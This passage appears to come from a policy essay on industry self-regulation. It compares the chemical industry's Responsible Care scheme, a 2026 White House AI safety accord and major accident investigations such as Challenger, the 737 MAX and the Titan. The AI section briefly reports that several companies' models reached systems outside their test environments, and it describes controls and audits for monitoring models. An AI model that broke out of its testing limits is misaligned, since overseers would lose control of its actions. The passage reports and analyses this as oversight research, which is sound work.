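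The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The scheme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it let companies choose their own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices.

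Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently broke the rules, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote their study.

Most American chemical companies did not belong to the association, so researchers could compare members with nonmembers. King and Lenox used reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as one would expect if careless companies joined to benefit from the association's reputation.

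Members of Responsible Care also cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, so they are more confident that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade, and without non-members for comparison, Responsible Care might easily have got the credit.

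These figures also allow a more favorable view of the scheme. After 1990, nonmembers improved faster than before while members continued at their old pace, and King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have drawn public attention to companies that hadn't joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Another difficulty is that companies that choose to join may differ from others in ways nobody has measured. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier draft of their paper gives an example. Suppose political pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, since it has to do some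 of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana enters the scheme too, although nothing about that plant has changed. If the scheme works, the Louisiana plant should then become cleaner than similar plants whose owners stayed out.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no such improvement between 1988 and 2001. In a few calculations in the earlier draft, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

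By contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, by the same two economists (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimates that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent. The study covered 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

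That figure is less certain than it sounds. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, according to the economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* In their model, more dangerous plants tended to belong to member companies, and member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the scheme. The estimated reduction therefore depends on how well the model predicts what would have happened without the scheme, and it is not statistically significant at the usual level. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large.

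Still, Responsible Care may have prevented accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the scheme made chief executives focus more on safety, because they had to sign their companies' reports and face other chief executives at regional meetings. That extra focus costs little, and fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and the law didn't limit several of the chemicals in question, so a company might gain nothing by polluting less. Peer pressure seems to work better when it pushes managers towards something that is already profitable.

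Independent checks can't explain why the two sets of results differ, because both end in 2001, before the scheme had third-party certification. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie answered the industry's critics by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all members in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

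The scheme may therefore work better now than it did in these studies. King, quoted in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, though he thinks these programmes also need a threat from regulators or campaigners. An honest certifier can still approve a company that hasn't become any cleaner if the rules set no target for emissions.

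### The White House accord on AI

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page safety agreement that uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of protection:

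1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
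4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and left open the possibility that the government would one day turn the measures into law.

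At first the accord had no deadlines either. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is weaker. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

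The table compares the accord with the two older schemes.

| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care before certification) | AI (White House accord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can punish a member? | Other chief executives can shame it, and the federal regulator can close its plant | The trade association could expel it, but had expelled nobody by 2000 | Nobody, under the accord itself |
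| Who sees the results? | The plant's chief executive and INPO's members; the regulator gets some data | The trade association, which received companies' assessments of themselves | The company's own board committee |
| Do insurers or the state back it? | Both do | Ordinary safety and pollution laws applied, but no agency enforced the codes | The White House negotiated it but has no legal power to enforce it |
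| Does one member's failure hurt all? | Yes, even when the accident is in another country | Yes, through the industry's shared reputation | A catastrophe probably would; a smaller failure may help rivals |

On most of these points, the accord looks more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. It improves on Responsible Care by requiring an outside auditor from the start, but each AI company will choose its own auditor, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat. INPO, by contrast, inspects every nuclear plant against common standards. An AI company's board may not learn that its controls are worse than a competitor's unless the two companies choose to share that information.

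Six companies can watch each other more easily than 160 can, which gives the AI industry one advantage over the chemical industry. King and Lenox suggest that small numbers helped INPO too, but they add that government regulation had reduced competition among the nuclear utilities. A utility in Georgia lost no customers by teaching one in Ohio to run its reactor better. An AI company that shares what it has learned, or delays a model to fix a fault, may lose business to its competitors.

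AI companies also have less reason to protect each other's reputations when failures are small, since unhappy customers can switch to a rival. Still, companies seem to share some of the consequences of each other's failures. Mascellino notes that the accord's wording on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models reached systems outside their test environments. The other signatories accepted the same wording.

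Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed an American body to test advanced models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers. In late September, the three companies hoped to launch their body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

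The stockbrokers' authority can fine its members or bar them from the industry, and a federal agency supervises it. The three AI companies plan to launch their own body without government oversight. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants companies to have a duty to fix the faults testers find. If the new body can only publish standards, a company that fails its tests could release the model anyway.

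### When slowing down looks like collusion

Even if AI companies wanted to punish one another for moving too fast, competition law might stop them. The chemical industry had a milder version of this problem. King and Lenox say antitrust rules were part of the reason its association had so little control over members.

If every bakery in a town agreed to bake less bread, prices would rise and customers would suffer. American courts normally treat agreements between competitors to restrict output as illegal without asking whether they also did some good. An agreement between AI companies to delay their models could look much the same. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies the law to four ways of pausing after a model fails a safety test:

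- If each company decides for itself to pause, there is little legal risk, because the companies have not agreed on anything.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable.
- If they all promise to pause when a shared auditor tells them that any company's model has failed, the risk remains. They could argue that the auditor is independent and its tests objective, which might persuade a court to weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.
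- If a law requires them to pause, they do not break antitrust law by obeying it.

The planned standards body could probably publish common tests without much legal trouble, because courts usually weigh the benefits of that kind of cooperation. It would face a much greater legal risk if it told OpenAI to stop work because a Google model had failed.

Companies have to worry about private lawsuits as well as the government. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). On Felstead's account of the law, the subscribers would need to prove more than similar opinions, because companies that slow down separately have not conspired.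 But the threat of a lawsuit could make executives reluctant to discuss a slowdown.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work does not have to wait for one. Some evidence supports his view. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and Felstead notes that several AI companies already share safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But neither arrangement required anyone to slow down, and a joint pause carries the greatest legal risk.

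*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense because a few large companies already dominate AI, and permission to cooperate on safety could give them cover for raising prices. Felstead gives the example of two companies that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that they can pay for safety research. Customers would pay more but might not get safer models.

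Regulators could issue guidance on which kinds of talks they consider harmless while still protecting customers through competition. But subscribers could still sue, and a court could still find an agreed pause to be an unlawful restriction on output. A law requiring companies to pause would solve both problems and would also bind companies that preferred to free ride. For now, the administration does not seem keen to write one. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration announced the accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

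## What accident investigations found about organisations and individuals

After a disaster, investigators can read private emails and question people under oath, which researchers studying a working company can rarely do. In the best-documented cases, they can trace a safety rule from when engineers wrote it to the fatal accident, and find out who objected, who overruled the objections and what each person stood to gain.

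### Two space shuttles

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing seven more. NASA, the American space agency, had known for years about the fault that caused each accident.

On Challenger, hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings should have sealed. On Columbia, foam fell off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The shuttle's design specifications ruled out both faults, but NASA kept flying with them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes how people at NASA came to accept them:

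1. When a fault first appeared, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and it flew again.
2. That decision set a precedent. Engineers took later damage as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected.
3. When worse damage appeared and the shuttle still came home, they widened the range of damage they considered normal.
4. Managers lowered the official risk rating. They moved the booster joint out of NASA's most critical category, and in the month before Challenger's launch they closed the problem in the reporting system.

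Something similar happened with the foam. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this incident a lower status than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who wrote a book about the Challenger launch, calls this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept a known departure from a standard because it has not yet caused disaster. This can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule. NASA's engineers and managers took each step through the official review process, and in effect they rewrote the rule several times without deciding to lower their standards.

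A run of safe flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a fault has a 1-in-50 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number NASA completed before the Challenger accident, would still be 62 percent.

The night before Challenger's launch, forecasters predicted unusual cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because they feared the cold would affect the O-rings, but they had no test data to prove it. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disliked the minimum temperature they proposed and asked, "when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then left the conference call to talk privately. A senior executive told them to think like managers instead of engineers. The managers voted without the engineers and withdrew the company's objection.

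With Columbia, the argument came after launch, when film showed that a large piece of foam had hit the shuttle. Engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit. Managers cancelled the first request, which had not gone through the proper channels, and told the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for pictures. Without the pictures, the engineers couldn't show that the damage was dangerous. As with Challenger, they had to prove that the flight was unsafe, reversing the usual requirement to prove that it was safe.

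In both cases, the managers were under pressure to keep to a schedule. Linda Ham, who chaired Columbia's mission management team, was also going to manage launch integration for the next flight, and the board concluded that her priority was to avoid delaying that flight.

### Why it happened twice

The Rogers Commission, the official inquiry into the Challenger accident, criticised NASA's schedule pressure, poor communication and weak safety staff. NASA redesigned the booster joint, appointed new directors at three of its centres and set up a safety office at its headquarters. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problems under different managers, presidents and Congresses. Board member Steven Wallace said, "It didn't get fixed last time," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*.

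This is good evidence for the structural explanation, the view that people's conduct follows from their position. The ideal test would be to replace the leaders and change nothing else, and NASA unintentionally came fairly close to doing that. If a few reckless managers had caused the Challenger disaster, their successors should have behaved differently.

The successors faced much the same incentives. Politicians still approved NASA's ambitious plans and then limited its budget. The shuttle programme lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA saved money partly by cutting safety staff. NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority over safety throughout the agency that the Rogers Commission had wanted. Many safety staff still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the factories they audited.

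However, we can't tell from the recurrence which part of the structure was to blame, because tight budgets, weak safety offices and NASA's confident "can-do" culture all lasted from one accident to the next. The chapter of the board's report that compares the accidents is also not independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The cases also differed in their paper trails. Booster engineers had documented their growing concern before Challenger, but the board found no such trail about the foam.

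The board wrote that individuals must always take responsibility for their actions and that leaders create an organisation's culture. But it argued that NASA could not solve its problems just by replacing people.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the crashes partly to competition with Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, promising that it would burn up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing chose to put new engines on the old 737, which an industry analyst estimated would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aeroplane.

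Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would make the MAX cheaper for airlines to adopt. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aeroplane if regulators required it. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option to buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

The larger engines made the MAX less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor failed, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

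Boeing's employees had seen several warnings. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Within hours, it got permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that MCAS was now more powerful.

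Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to judge on its behalf whether a design meets federal rules. This gives the regulator expertise it would struggle to hire, but the employees still work for the company they are checking. At least four of Boeing's authorised employees knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

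In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work, and more than 520 took part. Of those who answered, 39 percent said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured employees' perceptions, not how often pressure changed a decision. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later stressed to Congress that 97 percent knew how to report undue pressure. This shows that Boeing had explained its procedure, but the explanation would be of little help if employees were afraid to use the procedure.

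A draft FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had complied with federal rules when it certified the MAX. The rules did not require Boeing to tell the FAA about the ten-second test. Boeing did break one requirement by delivering aeroplanes with a sensor-disagreement warning that did not work, though the FAA did not consider that warning necessary for safety. On the whole, better compliance would not have prevented the crashes, because the rules allowed an unsafe design.

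The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's account of Boeing's motives therefore deserves some caution, but most of the facts above come from Boeing's own emails, tests and contracts.

Boeing, unlike a judgment-proof company, had a strong financial reason to prevent a disaster. By January 2020, it put the cost of the MAX's grounding at more than $18 billion. Saving $400 million by avoiding simulator training would not have justified adding even a 3 percent chance of such a loss. But Boeing's managers had more immediate reasons to hurry. The programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room. After the MAX's first flight, Boeing gave its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options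 to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Teal had approved the more powerful MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect when an employer rewards speed.

Individual leaders can also create such incentives. Harry Stonecipher, who became Boeing's president after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, said he had meant to change its culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Employees told the committee that costs and schedules gradually came to matter more than engineering. Stonecipher's remark suggests that the change was partly his choice, though the employees may remember the old Boeing too fondly.

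### The door plug

In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that built the MAX, warned the factory's general manager that exhausted workers were skipping established procedures. He suggested stopping the production line for a while. According to Pierson, when he said the military would stop in such a situation, the general manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the problems Pierson described contributed to either crash.

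In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed the panel to allow a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. No one had recorded the removal, as required, so no inspector knew to check the panel. Nobody died, largely because the seats beside the hole were empty.

In its final findings in June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and the FAA for ineffective enforcement and audits. Unlike the design of MCAS, this was a failure of compliance. Boeing had a reasonable rule about recording removed parts, and its workers had repeatedly failed to follow it.

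By then, Congress had tightened the rules on delegation. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. In 2019, the FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new MAX aeroplanes. After the door-plug accident, it capped MAX production, so Boeing no longer fully controlled how fast it built them. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue certificates again in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the other weeks.

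Boeing also changed its bonuses, saying in 2024 that safety and quality would determine 60 percent of the annual score in its commercial aeroplane division, where financial results had previously counted for three quarters. This should weaken the reward for speed, but it may also give employees a reason to record fewer defects if their division earns more when recorded defects fall.

### Deepwater Horizon

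On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. *Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the presidential commission that investigated, listed nine decisions that made the blowout more likely. Most saved time on a rig that cost BP roughly $1 million a day.

For example, a Halliburton engineer recommended 21 devices to keep the well's steel pipe centred so that cement would fill the space around it evenly, but BP used six. BP also sent home a team that could have checked the finished cement. When a pressure test then suggested that the well was not sealed, the men on the rig accepted a harmless explanation for the reading and carried on.

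The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said in November 2010 that his team had found no case of anyone consciously choosing money over safety. That doesn't clear the companies, because decisions can favour speed without anyone consciously making that choice. Each shortcut clearly saved hours and seemed to add little danger, and the commission found that BP had no adequate process for judging their combined risk.

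The work was also split between several companies, so each could assume that another was dealing with a danger. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement. Halliburton had test results suggesting that the cement mixture could be unstable, but did not point this out to BP. Transocean had narrowly avoided a similar blowout in the North Sea four months earlier, but the lessons never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

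The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also had competing goals. It oversaw offshore safety, but it leased out the seabed and collected billions of dollars in oil revenue as well. The commission concluded that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety. The government later gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

American law at the time also limited an oil company's liability for economic damages from an offshore spill to $75 million, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP paid far more, but a company that expected the limit to apply would have had little financial reason to prevent damages above it. The commission wanted Congress to raise the limit.

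The US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted the oil industry to create a safety institute modelled on INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body. It warned that the American Petroleum Institute (API) was unsuitable for the job because it was the industry's main lobbyist. In 2011, the API set up the industry's Center for Offshore Safety.

### The Titan submersible

The strongest case for individual conduct as a cause of accidents is the Titan, a small submersible that imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic in June 2023. All five people on board died, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, which built the vessel.

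The US Coast Guard's 2025 report concluded that the Titan accident was preventable and that Rush's negligence had contributed to the deaths. Rush had built the hull from carbon fibre, an unusual material for such a deep-diving vessel, and refused to have independent experts certify it. In 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that the hull might not be safe. The company fired and later sued him. Outside specialists also urged Rush to get the Titan certified. In 2022, passengers and crew heard a loud bang as the Titan surfaced, and its sensors afterwards recorded a change in how the hull behaved under pressure. OceanGate kept using the Titan without properly investigating.

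Rush was risking his own life, so a financial penalty could hardly have given him a better reason to be careful. Economic models of safety usually assume that people neglect dangers that mostly threaten others. Rush seems instead to have misjudged the danger, and he removed or ignored the people who might have corrected him.

After the accident, Will Kohnen, who chaired an industry committee on crewed submersibles, said that ten existing vessels could dive as deep as the Titanic and that all except the Titan were certified. The other operators worked in much the same market as OceanGate and under the same weak rules. Some of their vessels belonged to governments or research institutes, which have less need to save money, but even this rough comparison suggests that the rules alone did not make OceanGate reckless.

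However, the rules allowed Rush to continue. OceanGate dived in international waters, did not register the Titan with any country and called its paying customers "mission specialists", which helped it avoid the rules for passenger vessels. Lochridge complained to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, but the investigation moved slowly and he dropped his complaint. The Coast Guard considered this a missed chance for the government to step in. OceanGate was also short of money, and a former engineering director testified that it had asked staff to go without pay for a time.

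Rush's character therefore explains why the danger arose better than it explains why nobody stopped him. Rush could overrule everybody at OceanGate, so his judgment mattered much more than any one person's at Boeing, where several layers of managers and officials had to miss or accept the problem.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce disasters however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

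The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island prompted Perrow's theory and illustrates it. A valve in the reactor's cooling system stuck open. A control-room light suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Misleading readings from other instruments led the operators to think that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. None of these faults was remarkable alone. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make a system less safe, because they add parts that can interact. He thought society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

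Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run dangerous systems for years with remarkably few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and aircraft carriers. These high-reliability researchers credited the safety record to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let the person with the most relevant knowledge take over in an emergency, whatever their rank. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop aircraft from landing.

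The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No American weapon has ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists, but Sagan found a long list of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters with nuclear weapons because they thought a war had begun.

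Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. He also found that military organisations learned poorly from close calls, partly because people hid mistakes to avoid blame. The optimists can answer that none of the close calls became a nuclear explosion, so something in the system worked. Evidence can't easily settle the argument, because a supporter of Perrow can always say that an organisation without an accident hasn't been running long enough to have one.

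The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used ideas from both theories but thought neither fully explained its case. Neither fully explains the other disasters described here either. Perrow's theory is about combinations of faults that nobody foresaw, but engineers had warned about the O-rings, the MCAS sensor and the Titan's hull. These accidents were probably avoidable, even if some accidents are inevitable.

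### The organisations nobody investigates

Investigators almost always study organisations that have had a disaster. Suppose they find that nine out of ten of these had ignored a warning from an engineer. That would be damning if only one in ten safe organisations had done the same, but if nine in ten had, an ignored warning would be almost useless for predicting accidents. Investigators rarely know which is true, because they seldom search the emails of organisations that haven't had an accident.

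Hindsight makes this worse, because an investigator who already knows which fault killed the crew can easily pick out the memos about it from all the others. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, compared launching shuttles with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows he might die, while NASA's staff believed the faults were minor. The staff had many other problems, and they did stop launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts that looked more dangerous.

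An investigator's job may also influence its findings. The Columbia board had to recommend changes to an agency that would keep flying, so it had reason to look for causes that NASA could fix. The Coast Guard can refer people for prosecution, so it had to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. These different tasks may partly explain why one investigation emphasised NASA's faulty system and the other emphasised OceanGate's reckless chief executive.

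The Columbia board tried to look beyond disasters by comparing NASA with three programmes with good safety records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its managers encouraged dissent, and if nobody disagreed with a proposal, they had to look for its weaknesses themselves. Project managers in the Navy's submarine safety programme, set up two months after the loss of the USS Thresher in 1963, could not relax a safety requirement without approval from separate technical authorities. The programme was also relatively immune to budget pressure. At NASA, the managers responsible for cost and schedule could waive safety requirements much more easily.

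In the third programme, the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, independently checks the US Air Force's rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. Some of that gap could come from the Air Force using better-tested rockets or spending more on each launch.

These comparisons support the board's main recommendation, that the people who decide whether to waive a safety requirement should not also be responsible for the budget and schedule. But the board chose programmes already known for their safety, and did not look for organisations that had a disaster despite giving their safety engineers the same independence.

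## Surveys and insider accounts of individual conduct

Stockton Rush ignored warnings about the Titan that a more careful chief executive might have heeded, but one case can't show how much people usually differ. The individual explanation holds only if people in the same position, with the same pay, rivals and penalties, make different choices often enough to affect safety.

### Bad apples, bad cases and bad barrels

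Psychologists have spent decades asking people whether they would, for example, pad an expense claim or hide a defect, then comparing their answers with their personalities and workplaces. In 2010, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño combined 136 samples from this research, covering 43,914 employees and students. They sorted the influences on unethical choices into "bad apples" (the person), "bad cases" (the issue) and "bad barrels" (the organisation).

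The table shows some of their results, as summarised in *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019). A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, while 1 or −1 means one predicts the other perfectly.

| Influence | What researchers measured | Correlation with unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for gain | 0.27 |
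| Person | A belief that outside forces control one's life | 0.13 |
| Person | More advanced moral reasoning | −0.16 |
| Issue | Wide agreement that the act is wrong | −0.34 |
| Organisation | A climate of self-interest | 0.14 |
| Organisation | A climate of concern for others, or of following rules | About −0.3 |

These links are modest. With a correlation of 0.27, about 59 percent of the more manipulative half of a workforce would also be in the more unethical half, compared with 41 percent of the less manipulative half. Age and sex made little difference.

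People were also less willing to act unethically when more harm would follow, which suggests that higher stakes make individuals more careful. But they also responded to how concentrated the harm was, so an engineer may refuse to endanger one colleague yet accept a tiny risk to each of a million strangers, even when that adds up to more expected deaths.

The table's correlations may not show that the issue matters most and the person least, because a correlation depends on how much each influence varies among the people studied. The issue will seem very important if researchers give students stories that range from a borrowed pencil to a fatal defect, while a strict boss will seem not to matter if everyone in the study works for that boss.

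The three influences also overlap. Manipulative people may choose to work at ruthless companies and win promotion there, so a bad workplace may partly reflect the character of the people it attracts and promotes. Employees usually rate their own workplace's ethics, and those who cheat may call it selfish to excuse themselves. Studies of ordinary staff may also understate how much leaders' character matters. Barends and colleagues cite another review in which manipulative and narcissistic traits were more strongly linked to harmful conduct among people in authority.

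Kish-Gephart and her colleagues found that having a code of conduct made little difference, while enforcing one was associated with clearly fewer unethical choices. But in experiments described by Barends and colleagues, sales managers punished their best sellers more leniently than poor ones for the same misconduct, even when company policy prescribed the punishment. A company might likewise be lenient with a brilliant engineer who skips safety tests.

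Loyalty can also make people behave worse. In another set of studies in the same review, employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to act unethically on its behalf, especially when it was competing with another organisation. This is a concern for any company that hires people for their devotion to its mission, because someone who believes the world will be safer if her company wins can easily justify cutting corners to help it win.

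### Following managers between companies

A company with a careful boss may be safe because of the boss or may have been safe already. To distinguish between these possibilities, Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed just over 500 top managers who worked at two or more of about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999.

Suppose a steel company usually has five injuries per 100 workers a year, but only four under one manager. She then moves to a paper company, where injuries also fall a fifth below its usual level. One manager's record could be luck. But if many managers each saw similar changes in injury rates at both of their employers, after allowing for changes in each firm's size and finances, it would suggest that they took a personal style with them.

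Bertrand and Schoar applied this reasoning to financial decisions, not injuries. Knowing who the managers were let them explain, on average, a little over four percentage points more of the variation in firms' policies than the firms' own characteristics explained alone. Cost-cutting was one of the areas where managers mattered most. This is relevant to safety because a manager looking for savings may cut training or maintenance.

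But companies choose their managers. A board that wants to cut costs may hire a known cost-cutter, who then carries out a change the board had already decided to make. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tested this by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to their firm's policies, such as death. If personal style mattered much, policies should have changed unusually sharply under their successors, but they didn't. Unusually large changes came only after other kinds of departure, and they were larger when the board probably had more candidates.

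Fee and colleagues also concluded that managers don't carry their styles between employers, and that the usual statistical test for such styles is unsuitable. Their results don't rule out that individuals matter, because a board looking for a cost-cutter must believe that some people cut costs better than others. But the owners' incentives influence who gets the job.

English public hospitals are a closer comparison with safety, since a badly run hospital can kill patients. In *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, Janke, Propper and Sadun (2018) tracked chief executives who moved between hospitals. Their pay differed, which suggests hospitals thought some were better than others. Yet the study found little evidence that individual chief executives affected hospitals' performance, including how patients fared. Similarly, New York's emissions inspectors adopted the pass rate of whichever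 garage they joined. Both results favour the structural explanation, though the head of a public hospital may have less freedom than the head of a private company.

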